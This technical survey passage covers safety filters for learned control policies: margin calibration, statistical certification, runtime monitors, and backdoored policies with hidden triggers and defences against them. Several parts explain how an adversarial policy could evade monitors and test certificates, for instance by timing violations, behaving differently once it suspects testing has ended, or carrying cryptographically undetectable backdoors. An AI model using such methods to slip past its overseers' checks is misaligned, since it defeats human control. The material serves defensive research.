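The Go programs lost to opponents that had been trained to beat them, but a policy can expose a filter's errors without being trained to do so. Ordinary training can make a policy depend on its filter, and it can bring the policy into states unlike those in the data used to set the filter's safety margin.

### What ordinary learners do behind a filter

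A learner trained behind a safety filter, or shield, may never stop proposing unsafe actions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2017) gives the example of a 100-litre water tank whose valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. Up to two litres per second flow in while the valve is open, so the shield doesn't let it open above 93 litres. If the learner proposes to open the valve at 95 litres, the shield keeps it closed and the learner receives the reward for a closed valve. If the learner credits that reward to its own proposal, it values "open" as highly as "closed", and an optimal policy can include the unsafe proposal. Penalizing rejected proposals discourages them but doesn't guarantee that they disappear. Alshiekh and colleagues conclude that the shield has to stay on after training, with or without the penalty.

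In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained policies to play a two-player version of the computer game Snake, in which a snake loses if it runs into itself or its opponent. After training, each policy played 1,000 games with the shield and 1,000 without it.

| Training | Wins without the shield | Wins with the shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 870 | 913 |
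| Shield | 698 | 906 |
| Strict shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 776 | 919 |
| Permissive shield, with a penalty for each blocked move | 741 | 925 |

With the shield on, the four policies were about equally good and never lost through a collision. Without the shield, the policy trained without it was clearly the best. The penalties helped less than one might expect, perhaps because the learner was punished for moves that could lead to a collision but never experienced one.

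The effect was larger in *CBF-RL*, by Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025). They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal among obstacles and tested it in 1,000 random layouts. A policy trained with a barrier filter succeeded in 98.8% of layouts with the filter and 38.7% without it. A policy trained and tested without a filter succeeded in 51.4%. When training with the filter also penalized proposed actions that the filter had to change, the policy succeeded in 92.7% of layouts without the filter. A policy can therefore learn much of what the filter enforces if the reward includes such a penalty, but this gives no guarantee for a policy with other aims.

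Removing the filter reduces performance, but a policy that keeps it can earn as much as the best policy that is always safe. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* proves this for a perfect filter, the same idealization as in the robot competition. The result holds for a policy that is optimal for the filtered system and used with the same filter. The filter never changes the best safe policy's actions, so the filtered learner can do at least as well. It can't do better, because whatever it proposes, the filtered result is a safe policy. The theorem also assumes bounded rewards, a safe start and a system whose behaviour doesn't change over time. In tests with a simulated car, a rollout filter prevented every violation during training, and the final reward matched or exceeded that of learners without a filter.

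The Snake and navigation results don't contradict this theorem, since performance collapsed only after the experimenters had removed the filter. In practice, though, a filter can stop a learner from learning. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten policies to balance a pole on a moving cart, and four never learned the task. In one of these runs, the filter turned 55% of the possible proposals into the same action, so the learner's estimate of future reward barely differed between proposals and gave it no direction in which to improve. A small penalty on the filter's corrections fixed all four runs, but it did not make the policies safe without the filter. When Kushwaha and Biron switched the filter off, 15% and 30% of episodes on two cart tasks were unsafe.

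The theorem's one remaining condition is that the filter must be exact, and few real filters are. How well an inexact filter works depends on whether its safety margin covers its model's errors under the trained policy's behaviour.

### How engineers calibrate a margin

Kushwaha and Biron's filter uses a *Koopman model*, which describes the state by a longer list of features $z$, chosen so that the next step is nearly linear:

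$$z_{k+1} \approx A z_k + B u_k.$$

Least squares fits the matrices $A$ and $B$ to recorded runs. The barrier function is also linear in the features, $h(z) = c^\top z + d$. The model's error in predicting the barrier is

$$e_k = c^\top\big(z_{k+1} - A z_k - B u_k\big).$$

The filter adds a margin $m$ to its condition:

$$h(A z_k + B u_k) \ge (1-\gamma)\,h(z_k) + m, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1.$$

The true next value of the barrier is the predicted value plus $e_k$. If $e_k \ge -m$, the true value is at least $(1-\gamma)h(z_k)$, and so not negative. The guarantee for this step requires only this bound on the error and an available action that satisfies the condition. Coverage here means the share of steps on which the error stays within the margin.

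*Conformal prediction* is a method for choosing $m$ from data. Take $n$ recorded errors, sort them by size, and set $m$ to the error at position

$$j = \lceil (1-\alpha)(n+1) \rceil.$$

With 99 recorded errors and $\alpha = 5\%$, the margin is the 95th smallest recorded error. The errors can follow any distribution, as long as the new error and the recorded ones are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of the 100 errors is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, and therefore within the margin.

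Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but errors recorded under one policy are usually not exchangeable with an error that occurs under another, because the second policy visits different states and takes different actions. The second policy's errors could exceed every recorded error at every step, and the margin calculation would not reveal this because it uses only the recorded errors.

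The 95% also applies to only one new error. If a filter has to work for 1,000 consecutive steps, dividing a 5% risk equally among them leaves 0.005% per step. The formula then needs at least 19,999 recorded errors, because otherwise position $j$ lies beyond the end of the list. Kushwaha and Biron calculate that the margin would have to be infinite for their robot-control tasks. Two earlier versions of their paper included conformal safety theorems, which they withdrew for these two reasons.

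### Why coverage fell to 3%

Kushwaha and Biron recorded data from a trained policy with a little random noise added to its actions, a common way to collect such data. They fitted the model, calibrated the margin to 95% coverage, and measured coverage on other trained policies. On new episodes of the policy that produced the data, coverage was 94 to 96%, so they had calibrated the margin correctly. The table shows coverage on the other policies, first with the usual weak noise and then with noise roughly six to fifteen times as strong.

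| Simulated robot | Weak noise: median policy | Weak noise: worst policy | Strong noise: median policy | Strong noise: worst policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, holding position | 72% | 3% | 96% | 18% |
| Quadrotor in a vertical plane, following a path | 54% | 18% | 88% | 39% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions, holding position | 80% | 10% | 96% | 85% |
| Quadrotor in three dimensions, following a path | 31% | 15% | 93% | 78% |
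| Walker, with two legs | 23% | 7% | 64% | 29% |
| HalfCheetah, a running robot | 18% | 0.2% | 53% | 2% |

None of these policies was adversarial. They had all trained on the same tasks, and coverage was lower the further their actions were from the recorded policy's.

This happens because the recorded policy chose its actions almost entirely from the state. In one data set, only about 3% of the variation in the actions was independent of the state. Least squares then can't separate the effect of an action from the effect of the state that prompted it. Suppose a system follows $x_{k+1} = x_k + u_k$ and the recorded policy always chooses $u_k = -0.5\,x_k$. Every recorded step then satisfies $x_{k+1} = 0.5\,x_k$. The true model fits these data perfectly, but so does $x_{k+1} = -u_k$, in which the action has the opposite effect. The two models' predictions differ as soon as another policy takes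 over and chooses different actions.

This is close to what happened with the three-dimensional quadrotor. The model's estimates of how strongly each of the four motors changes the vertical speed were off by +37%, +352%, +92% and −238%. The last estimate had the wrong sign, so in the model, speeding up that motor made the quadrotor sink. The errors largely cancelled out for the recorded policy's actions, where coverage stayed near its target.

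### Why a larger margin was not enough

Kushwaha and Biron measured the weak-noise model's errors again under the new policy and widened the margins to match. Coverage recovered, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. The margin for the altitude limit was then larger than the biggest correction the motors could make in one step on one of the two quadrotors, and more than half of it on the other. The filter would often find no action that satisfied its condition.

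*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the calibrated margin causes the violation. The state $x$ must stay at or above zero. The model is $\dot x = u$, but the system follows $\dot x = -(1+x)u$, so a positive $u$ lowers $x$ instead of raising it. The recorded policy always applies $u = -1$, which moves $x$ away from zero, and every recorded run is safe. For one-second runs that start between 0 and 1, the margin for 95% coverage is about 6.3. At the edge of the safe set the filter therefore requires $u \ge 6.3$, and the system leaves the safe set at a speed of at least 6.3.

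No other margin would help. With a margin of $r$, the filter requires $u \ge r$ at the edge, where the model's error is $2u$, at least twice the margin. Each recalibration would measure a larger error, and the larger margin would require a stronger action, which would increase the error again. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues describe the general problem as circular, because the margin determines the policy and the policy determines the errors the margin has to cover.

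Stronger noise addresses the cause by varying the actions independently of the state, so least squares can measure their effect. On the quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane, it reduced the error in this estimate to 0.1%, and the margins became smaller. On the three-dimensional quadrotor, errors between −25% and +12% remained. Stronger noise can also cause new errors. In one noisy episode, the quadrotor spun until its heading angle jumped from one end of its numerical range to the other, and this single step distorted the whole fit until Kushwaha and Biron corrected for it.

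Better data raised coverage for typical policies, but coverage still depended on the policy. When Kushwaha and Biron ran the data collection three times with different random seeds, median coverage on the quadrotor tasks stayed between 88% and 99%, but the lowest coverage for a single policy was 18%, 25% and 40% in the three runs. The lowest values came from policies that drove the motors to their limits, which an adversarial policy could also do.

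On the walking and running robots, even strong noise left coverage far below 95%, probably because the features describe contact with the ground poorly. There, Kushwaha and Biron adjusted the margin after every training step:

$$m \leftarrow m + g\,\big(0.95 - \mathbf{1}\{|e_k| \le m\}\big),$$

where $g$ is a small constant and the last term is 1 if the margin covered the error and 0 if it did not. A miss raises the margin 19 times as much as a covered step lowers it, so over a long run about one step in twenty is a miss. With a fixed margin the Walker exceeded its speed limit on 31.9% of steps and the HalfCheetah on 72.3%. With the adjusted one the figures were 2.4% and 0.0%.

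This rule keeps the long-run average near 95% for any sequence of errors, provided the margin can grow large enough. The average doesn't determine when the misses occur. A long stretch of predictable motion lowers the margin, and an adversarial policy could then time its misses to cause a violation.

### When an error beyond the margin matters

Low coverage does not always mean frequent accidents. If the executed action exceeds the filter's requirement by a surplus $s$, the barrier condition fails only if

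$$e_k < -(m+s).$$

A drone far above its minimum altitude has a large surplus, so even a poor prediction does no harm. On the quadrotor tasks, the main policies trained behind the filter had a surplus smaller than the margin on fewer than 3% of steps, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1%. None of their test episodes violated a limit that the filter enforced. The surplus was smaller than the margin on 69% of steps for the Walker and 99% for the HalfCheetah, because a runner earns more reward by staying close to its speed limit. The condition failed on 1.9% of steps for the Walker and 4.8% for the HalfCheetah, even though the margin covered at least 95% of the prediction errors on those steps.

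An ordinary quadrotor policy can stay safe with a badly calibrated filter because it rarely needs the filter. But an adversarial policy can keep the surplus near zero and choose actions that the model predicts poorly.

A margin that is correct for one machine also does not carry over to another. Kushwaha and Biron made the simulated quadrotor 5% heavier, and it broke its altitude limit in every three-dimensional episode. They then gave the filter the simulator's own physical model for the original weight, which reduced its prediction errors by a factor of 10 to 1,000, but the quadrotor still broke the limit in every episode. Thrust commands were limited to within 10% of what hovering requires, so the extra weight used up half of the spare lift. In the filter theorem's terms, the added weight was a disturbance outside $D$.

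### An exact test of the policy and filter together

Because the errors depend on the policy and the policy's behaviour depends on the margin, Kushwaha and Biron propose testing the complete system. They freeze the policy and the filter, run $n$ new episodes and count the unsafe ones. If $k$ episodes are unsafe, they calculate how likely such a good result would be if the true risk per episode were $\alpha$:

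$$p = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\alpha^i(1-\alpha)^{n-i}.$$

The system passes if $p \le \delta$. A system with a risk above $\alpha$ passes with probability at most $\delta$. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, a system tested on 100 episodes passes only if no more than one of them is unsafe. With 200 episodes the limit is four, and with 300 it is eight. The test requires no model of the machine and no assumption about how errors at successive steps depend on one another, only that the episodes are independent runs of the same system under the same conditions.

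Engineers can also use the test to choose the margin. They fix a list of margins in advance, for example from eight times the calibrated value down to zero, and test each in order with new episodes. They stop at the first failure and keep the last margin that passed. This procedure can certify a margin that is too risky only if the first such margin on the list passes, which happens with probability at most $\delta$. The length of the list therefore doesn't weaken the guarantee.

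Kushwaha and Biron applied this to 80 policies that had trained behind the filter, with 300 episodes for each margin. They certified 68 of them. In 200 further episodes per policy, none of the 68 exceeded the 5% limit on unsafe episodes, and the worst had 4%. The 12 policies they did not certify all came from one of the two learning algorithms, on quadrotor tasks.

The difference between a certified margin and a calibrated one was clearest on the Walker. With the margin from training, 80% of its episodes were unsafe, because a small failure rate per step adds up over an episode. Certified margins two to four times as large reduced this to 0.1%, but the average reward fell from 2,546 to 318, largely because the robot moved slowly. Most quadrotor policies that passed needed no margin.

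But a larger margin isn't always safer. On the cart tasks, every policy failed at eight times the calibrated margin because no action could satisfy all the conditions at once. Kushwaha and Biron then wrote a second list with smaller margins and certified all 20 policies. Because they wrote it after seeing the first result, the combined procedure has an error probability of up to 10% instead of 5%.

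On a task in which a robot runs along a narrow corridor, the test rejected all five policies from the main learning method at every margin. To avoid a wall, the robot has to turn and then push, but the filter checks only one step ahead. It found no fully acceptable action on 10.6% of steps, and 26% of episodes were unsafe. A larger margin made acceptable actions even rarer.

The test also works for policies that trained without a filter. Of 120 such policies, 78 passed on their own and 114 passed after Kushwaha and Biron added the filter and tested the list of margins. The test makes no assumption about a policy's intentions, so a hostile policy would fail just as a clumsy one would, provided it causes violations at the same rate in the test as in use.

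The certificate covers one fixed policy with one fixed filter, under the test conditions. It no longer holds if the policy is trained further or the margin keeps adjusting. *Certificates from test runs and policies with hidden triggers* discusses policies that behave differently in tests. Repeated attempts also weaken the evidence. If engineers keep retraining a risky policy and testing each version until one passes, the probability that a version above the limit has passed can be as high as 51% after 14 attempts.

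The guarantee depends on the test conditions as well as the policy. Kushwaha and Biron ran another test in which each episode drew one of six conditions at random, such as a delayed action or extra weight. They certified 19 of 20 quadrotor policies. But up to 16% of the episodes with extra weight on the three-dimensional quadrotor remained unsafe, and the certificate held only because those episodes were a sixth of the total. An adversary that could choose the condition could pick extra weight every time, which would raise the overall unsafe rate to as much as 16%.

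A 5% risk per episode is also far too high for most machines. By the rule of three from the first section, establishing a limit of 0.1% requires about 3,000 episodes without a failure, and every change to the policy requires a new set of episodes.

### Guarantees that allow the policy to change

Several methods from 2025 and 2026 try to avoid recalibrating from scratch after every policy change. They differ mainly in what information they require about the new policy.

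| Method | What it assumes about the policy | What it limits |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary conformal margin | The same policy produces the records and the new errors | Probability that one new error exceeds the margin |
| Binomial certificate | One fixed policy, which behaves in use as it did in the test | Probability of an unsafe episode |
| Reweighting | The old and new policies' action probabilities are known | Average loss under the new policy |
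| Bounded updates | Each change is known in advance and limited in size | Probability of an unsafe run after the change |
| Monitor valid at any stopping time | Nothing | Probability of a false alarm |

*Reweighting* uses old records to estimate the risk of a new policy. Suppose the old policy $\pi_0$ takes a fast route 10% of the time and a slow one 90%, and the new policy $\pi_1$ takes each half the time. The fast route is then five times as common as before, so every accident recorded on it counts five times. In general, the average loss under the new policy is

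$$E_{\pi_1}[\ell] = E_{\pi_0}\!\left[\frac{\pi_1(a|x)}{\pi_0(a|x)}\,\ell(x,a)\right],$$

where $x$ is the situation, $a$ the action and $\ell$ the loss. If 4% of fast trips and no slow ones end in an accident, the risk rises from 0.4% to 2%.

The estimate becomes unreliable when the new policy favours actions that the old one rarely took, because a few records then carry nearly all the weight. Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, therefore limit how far the new policy may depart from a known safe one. They run a mixture in which no action gets more than $b$ times its old probability before rescaling:

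$$\pi_b(a|x) \propto \min\{\pi_1(a|x),\ b\,\pi_0(a|x)\}.$$

With $b = 2$, the fast route gets 20% and the slow one 50%, which rescale to 29% and 71%. The risk is then about 1.1%. The method starts with a small $b$ and raises it until the reweighted loss, with an allowance for the unknown next case, would exceed the tolerance. In a test where a language model designed sequences under fixed rules, the limit let the user control the share of designs that broke the rules, which soon rose above 80% without it.

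The proof allows the average loss to exceed the tolerance slightly, by an amount that depends on how much $b$ would change if one record were different. It also assumes exact weights, which take too long to compute, so the experiments used approximations. Finally, it assumes that the situations a policy meets keep coming from the same distribution. This assumption fits separate questions to a language model better than it fits a robot, whose actions determine the next situation. The weight for a whole robot run is the product of the ratios for all its steps, so a policy that makes each chosen action 10% more probable than before would have a weight of almost 14,000 after 100 steps.

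An adversarial policy could invalidate the method by reporting false probabilities, so the system around the policy has to compute the probabilities and draw the action itself, as with the budgets for random choices. Even then, the guarantee only covers an average. Prinster and colleagues point out that it is less informative about a particular action in a particular situation, so a policy could concentrate its losses in rare situations and stay within the tolerance.

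*Bounded updates* need no action probabilities but limit the size of each change. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, consider a car that shares the road with a pedestrian who reacts to it. From runs of the current driving plan $\pi_j$, they calculate a radius $q_j$ around the pedestrian's predicted path that contains the actual path with high probability. They then assume a known limit $L$ on how strongly the pedestrian can react to a change in the plan. For the next plan, a sufficient radius is

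$$r_{j+1} = q_j + L\,\lVert \pi_{j+1} - \pi_j \rVert,$$

where the last factor is the largest change in the car's commands at any moment. If the current radius is 1.2 metres, the commands change by at most 0.1 metres per second squared, and each unit of change can move the pedestrian by 3 metres, the next radius has to be 1.5 metres. The new plan in turn depends on the radius, so the two have to be chosen together. The car then drives with the new plan, the engineers collect new data, and the cycle repeats.

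The guarantee holds after every update, but it requires a safe first plan and a lot of data. For a 5% risk with 95% confidence, the radius formula requires at least 600 runs per update. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues' work on barrier filters uses the same idea to break the circular dependence between margin and policy, by limiting how much the model's error can grow from one update to the next.

In both methods the designers' algorithm makes the changes, so it can keep them small. A task policy that changes by itself may not keep them small. The engineers could limit the changes by comparing each command with the one the previous policy would have given, but the new policy would then stay close to the old one for as long as the limit applied. The constant $L$ would also have to hold for the worst change within the limit, but engineers who estimate it from ordinary updates would see only typical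 changes.

*Monitors valid at any stopping time* give up on predicting the new policy's risk and watch for evidence that it is too high. The binomial test needs a number of episodes fixed in advance. If engineers check the count after every episode and stop when it looks good, its error probability no longer holds. A monitor of this kind instead keeps a score that starts at 1 and multiplies it after each episode by

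$$\frac{q}{\alpha}\ \text{ if the episode was unsafe}, \qquad \frac{1-q}{1-\alpha}\ \text{ if it was safe},$$

where $\alpha$ is the permitted risk and $q$ is a higher risk that the engineers want to detect. For $\alpha = 5\%$ and $q = 20\%$, the factors are 4 and about 0.84. As long as the risk of each episode, given everything that happened before, is at most 5%, the expected score never rises. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the probability that the score ever reaches 20 to one in twenty, however long the monitor runs. An alarm at 20 is therefore false with a probability of at most 5%.

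This holds for a policy that learns, changes suddenly or knows the monitor's rule. Prinster and colleagues recommend monitors that use the same principle and conformal prediction to detect changes in the situations a policy faces.

The guarantee covers false alarms, not safety. At the start, three unsafe episodes in a row trigger the alarm. After 100 safe episodes, the score is so low that the alarm requires 15 unsafe episodes in a row. A policy that behaves well at first can therefore commit more violations later without being detected. Engineers can limit this by restarting the score regularly, but each restart adds another chance of a false alarm.

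If a single unsafe episode would be a disaster, the monitor has to track an earlier event, such as a miss, where the model error exceeds the filter's margin. Under a policy for which the margin covers only 3% of errors, nearly every step is a miss, and a monitor with the same factors would usually raise the alarm after three steps. But model errors tend to cluster, for example while a drone flies through a turn. The probability of a miss right after another miss can then be far above 5% even if the margin covers 95% of errors on average, so the monitor may raise false alarms even under the policy that supplied the calibration data.

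## Certificates from test runs and policies with hidden triggers

The binomial certificate, which bounds how often a fixed policy and filter fail, is valid only if the policy behaves in use as it did in the test. A *backdoor* breaks this premise. It is a hidden rule that changes a policy's otherwise normal behavior when the input contains a particular signal, the *trigger*. Someone may plant the rule during training, and the engineers who test the policy may never encounter the trigger.

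Suppose the trigger occurs in a share $q$ of episodes. Let $r_0$ be the share of episodes without the trigger that are unsafe, and $r_1$ the share of episodes with it. The overall unsafe rate is

$$r = (1-q)\,r_0 + q\,r_1.$$

If the trigger never occurs in the test, then $q = 0$ and $r_1$ has no effect on the result. With $\alpha$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, the certificate allows at most 8 unsafe episodes in 300. A policy with $r_0 = 1\%$ passes more than 99% of the time, even if it causes a violation whenever it receives the trigger. If an attacker then supplies the trigger in half of all episodes, 50.5% of episodes are unsafe.

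Rare events that nobody controls do less harm. A trigger that occurs at random in one episode out of 1,000 has a 74% chance of never appearing in the test, but it adds at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk as long as it stays that rare. The certificate fails when $q$ is larger in use than in the test.

### A trigger that no efficient test can find

Searching for the trigger instead of waiting for it to appear can be hopeless, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. Their theorems concern *classifiers*, programs that assign each input to a category. In their example, a bank hires a company to train a classifier that approves or rejects loan applications. The company plants a backdoor, then sells applicants tiny changes to their forms that guarantee approval.

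Call the two categories $-1$ and $1$. The backdoored classifier $\tilde h$ comes with a secret key, and whoever holds the key can turn any input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ with

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

The backdoor is *undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell $\tilde h$ from an honestly trained classifier noticeably better than by guessing. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem. A *black-box* undetectable backdoor is undetectable to testers who can only submit inputs and observe outputs, and a *white-box* undetectable one is undetectable even to testers who can also read every weight.

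The black-box theorem covers every training method. It assumes only that some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, as nearly all modern cryptography does. The construction uses a *digital signature*, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check with a public key. The backdoored classifier checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest and, if it is, overrides its ordinary answer.

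Random tests would also miss a fixed password inside the model, but someone who read the program could find the password and use it. A signature check reveals only the public key, so even with a full description of the model, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original. Seeing some triggered inputs doesn't help anyone produce new ones. A careful reader might still notice the signature check, so this construction doesn't guarantee white-box undetectability.

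The white-box theorem covers much less. One of its two cases is random Fourier features, a method that trains a network with a single hidden layer. The hidden weights are random and stay fixed, and training adjusts only the output weights. The attacker uses hidden weights that only look random, but otherwise follows the method exactly, on the customer's own data. Distinguishing these weights from truly random ones is at least as hard as certain problems about high-dimensional grids, called lattices, on which post-quantum cryptography relies. The other case is a similar network with a different hidden layer, and it relies on a different hardness assumption. Training usually changes every layer of a network, and Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether these backdoors could survive that.

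Further training does not reliably remove the signature backdoor. The same paper proves that an attacker can rewrite any network, using one extra layer, so that it computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

### From classifiers to control policies

The black-box argument also applies to control, because a policy also turns inputs into outputs and a test consists of a limited number of inputs. If no efficient tester can find an observation on which the backdoored policy and the honest one differ, every episode the tester can stage will go the same way with either policy. This includes episodes with a disturbance trained to cause failures, like the one that defeated the gameplay filter. The white-box theorem does not apply to control in the same way, because its proof depends on training methods that reinforcement learning rarely uses.

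The trigger is harder to deliver when the policy controls a physical machine, because sensor noise may corrupt the signature, although error-correcting codes can give it some tolerance. Digital messages are less noisy, so engineers can reduce the risk by limiting what a policy receives.

A policy can also change its behaviour without any outside signal. It might respond to a date, or to a sign that testing has ended, such as the difference between simulated and real camera images. Current AI models often suspect that they are being tested. In one pre-deployment test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of runs, according to results published with AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A policy that acts on such a suspicion could pass the test and fail in use, although the suspicion alone does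 not invalidate a certificate.

Engineers can make such signs less informative by drawing test episodes at random from ordinary operation, with a filter in place. A policy that waits until a set date to misbehave would still pass every test that ended before that date.

### Detecting triggered behaviour at runtime

Early defences for reinforcement learning tried to find the trigger. In *PolicyCleanse*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) consider games in which an opponent's movements act as the trigger. They train an opponent to make the suspected policy's reward collapse, let the opponent act for a while, then make it stand still and observe the policy. The method separated all the backdoored policies in their tests from the clean ones. But it relies on a search, and no efficient search succeeds against the signature construction.

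Two defences from 2026 look for unusual behaviour instead. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records 20,000 episodes of the suspected policy in an environment known to contain no triggers. It then fits a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction a variance, to these episodes. The variance is high for behaviour unlike the recordings, so a high value at one step suggests that the policy may have received a trigger. The model needs complete episodes, but the filter has to decide before the episode ends. PolicyGuard therefore joins the steps so far to the endings of recorded episodes and averages the variance over these combinations, leaving out the extreme values.

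Guo and Huang used AUROC to measure how well this score separates triggered steps from normal ones in seven games. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered step scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. PolicyGuard averaged 0.856 when the trigger was a small patch in the image and 0.859 when it was an opponent's movement.

They also tested backdoors that an attacker had written into the program as an if-statement, without training. PolicyCleanse fell to 0.503 on these, while PolicyGuard scored 0.868 for image patches and 0.878 for movements. The backdoor's internal workings make little difference to a method that uses only the policy's behaviour.

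PolicyGuard's detection rates are too low for a safety guarantee. Against a more recent attack on two Atari games, it detected 75% and 80% of triggered steps and raised false alarms on about 10% of normal ones. An episode of 200 normal steps would therefore produce about 20 false alarms. The missed steps matter less in these games, because a backdoored policy typically needs at least seven bad actions in a row to lose, but a single bad action may take a machine out of its safe set if it is already close to the edge.

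PolicyGuard also includes a theorem that the expected score is higher for triggered steps than for normal ones. The proof assumes that triggered behaviour is farther from the recorded data than normal behaviour. An adversarial policy could violate this assumption by doing something ordinary at the wrong moment. For example, a cart approaching a wall could hold its usual speed for half a second too long, which would look unusual only in relation to the wall.

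Guo and Huang tested attackers who adjusted their harmful actions to keep the score low. In two games, these attackers could not train an effective backdoor without making the policy play worse and raising the score. The result is encouraging, but it depends on such a backdoor being hard to train into a network. An attacker who writes the backdoor as an if-statement avoids that difficulty.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, add a response to the alarm. Their method compares the probability $p_k$ that the policy gives each action $k$ with the mean $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $\sigma_k$ from clean runs:

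$$\text{drift} = \frac12 \sum_k \left(\frac{p_k-\mu_k}{\sigma_k}\right)^2.$$

If an action normally has a probability of 20%, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, a rise to 40% adds 8 to the drift. When the drift has been, for five steps in a row, above the 95th percentile for clean steps, BehaviorGuard starts replacing actions. It replaces each one with probability one half, using the most common action at the same time step in clean runs.

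The method's AUROC was above 0.90 on all the Atari games tested. It also restored most of the lost performance, as these average scores show.

| Game | No trigger, no defence | Trigger, no defence | Trigger, with BehaviorGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 445 | 33 | 518 |
| Space Invaders | 722 | 114 | 783 |
| Seaquest | 1,663 | 141 | 1,656 |
| Pong | 16.9 | 2.1 | 18.2 |

Recovering a game score is easier than preventing every violation. If the cart checked its policy every tenth of a second while moving at 10 metres per second, four harmful actions would pass and the cart would travel 4 metres before the defence responded. Half of the later actions would still pass. The replacement action depends on the time step, not the state, so unlike a fallback policy it doesn't ensure that the machine stays safe.

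Yu and colleagues observed that backdoored policies choose slightly different actions even without a trigger, and they argue that this is unavoidable. That may be true of backdoors that attackers train into a network, but a signature backdoor leaves every output unchanged until it receives a valid signature. The evidence for BehaviorGuard is entirely empirical, and Yu and colleagues leave attackers who deliberately minimize this drift to future work. Both defences also need clean runs that resemble normal use, so a change in the environment can make honest behaviour look suspicious.

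### Removing a backdoor without finding it

People wash their hands without knowing whether there are germs on them. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, use this analogy for methods that provably remove a backdoor without detecting it. The underlying idea dates from the 1980s. Suppose a program for addition gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To add $x$ and $y$ reliably, pick a random number $u$ and use the program to compute

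$$(x+u) + (y-u).$$

This takes three calls to the program, so the result is wrong at most 45% of the time. The majority answer over many choices of $u$ is then almost certainly right, even if the program always fails on $x$ and $y$ themselves.

In the simplest machine learning case, the correct answer is nearly a linear function of $n$ input variables. To evaluate an input that an attacker may have chosen, the method picks two random points on a line with it. Each point, taken alone, looks like ordinary data. The defender can check that the model is accurate on nearly all ordinary data, so its answers at both points are probably good. The method extrapolates linearly from those answers to the original input, repeats this with new points and takes the median of the results.

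The method works against undetectable backdoors because it relies only on the model's measured accuracy. But the allowed error grows by a factor of $20n$, where $n$ is the number of input variables. With 50 variables, a model accurate to a millimetre would give repaired answers accurate only to a metre. Another version has a smaller error if the noise in the correct answers is harmless, and others handle polynomials and functions such as shallow decision trees.

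Few control problems meet the conditions. The correct answer must be a simple function, and the defender must know how ordinary inputs are distributed. A driving policy, for example, may have several good actions in one situation, and the best one can change abruptly when an obstacle appears. Where a nearly linear controller is good enough, engineers can usually design one themselves.

A simpler method is to add random noise to the input and average the outputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues show that this neutralizes triggers that change the input much less than the noise does. But an attacker who knows the noise level can prepare a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues add that an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on every input near a chosen one, which makes the average wrong too. Their own method avoids this because its random points usually lie far from the chosen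 input.

For reinforcement learning, Bharti, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense against Backdoor Policies in Reinforcement Learning*, remove part of each observation before the policy receives it. They assume that normal observations lie in a *subspace* $E$, a flat region with fewer dimensions than the full space, and that the trigger $f$ is perpendicular to it. If $P$ is the projection onto $E$, then

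$$P(s+f) = Ps + Pf = Ps,$$

so the policy receives the same input with or without the trigger. If one corner of a camera image is always black in normal use, for example, the projection turns a coloured patch there black again.

*ORAN-DEFEND* (2026) applies this defence to controllers for mobile-phone networks. It estimates the subspace from 2,048 clean observations, though eight were enough for full recovery in its experiments. The guarantee requires the trigger to lie outside the subspace and the triggered observations to be limited in size on average. It doesn't cover a trigger that meets the size limit but lies inside the subspace, as a date or an unusual sequence of ordinary observations can.

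The projection can also discard information that the policy needs. When Yu and colleagues tested Bharti and colleagues' defence on Breakout, the score with the trigger rose from 33 to 221, but the score without the trigger fell from 445 to 212.

### Filters that do not need to know

A safety filter's policy-independent guarantee holds whether or not the policy has a backdoor. The filter theorem covers a policy that behaves well for a year and then changes, so a trigger cannot cause a violation as long as the filter's premises hold.

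One of those premises is a correct bound on the model's errors. Test runs of the policy alone can't establish this bound, because they don't measure the errors that triggered behaviour would cause. The engineers also have to test extreme actions that they choose themselves.

Backdoors also matter if the filter contains a learned component from an outside supplier. A network that labels each action safe or unsafe is a classifier, so Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues' theorems apply to it directly. Whoever holds the backdoor key could flip the label from "unsafe" to "safe" with a small change to the input, and a hostile task policy might be able to make that change through the action it proposes.

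Formal verification does not fully solve this problem. A sound verifier never certifies a classifier as robust to small input changes if a backdoor makes it non-robust. But if the backdoor is white-box undetectable, an efficient verifier can't distinguish the backdoored classifier from an honest one, so it must almost always fail to certify the honest one too. Engineers can avoid the problem by training the monitor themselves. If they pay someone else for the computation, they can demand a cryptographic proof that the supplier followed the agreed training procedure, but they must also check that the random numbers used in training were truly random.

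## Monitors between AI agents and their tools

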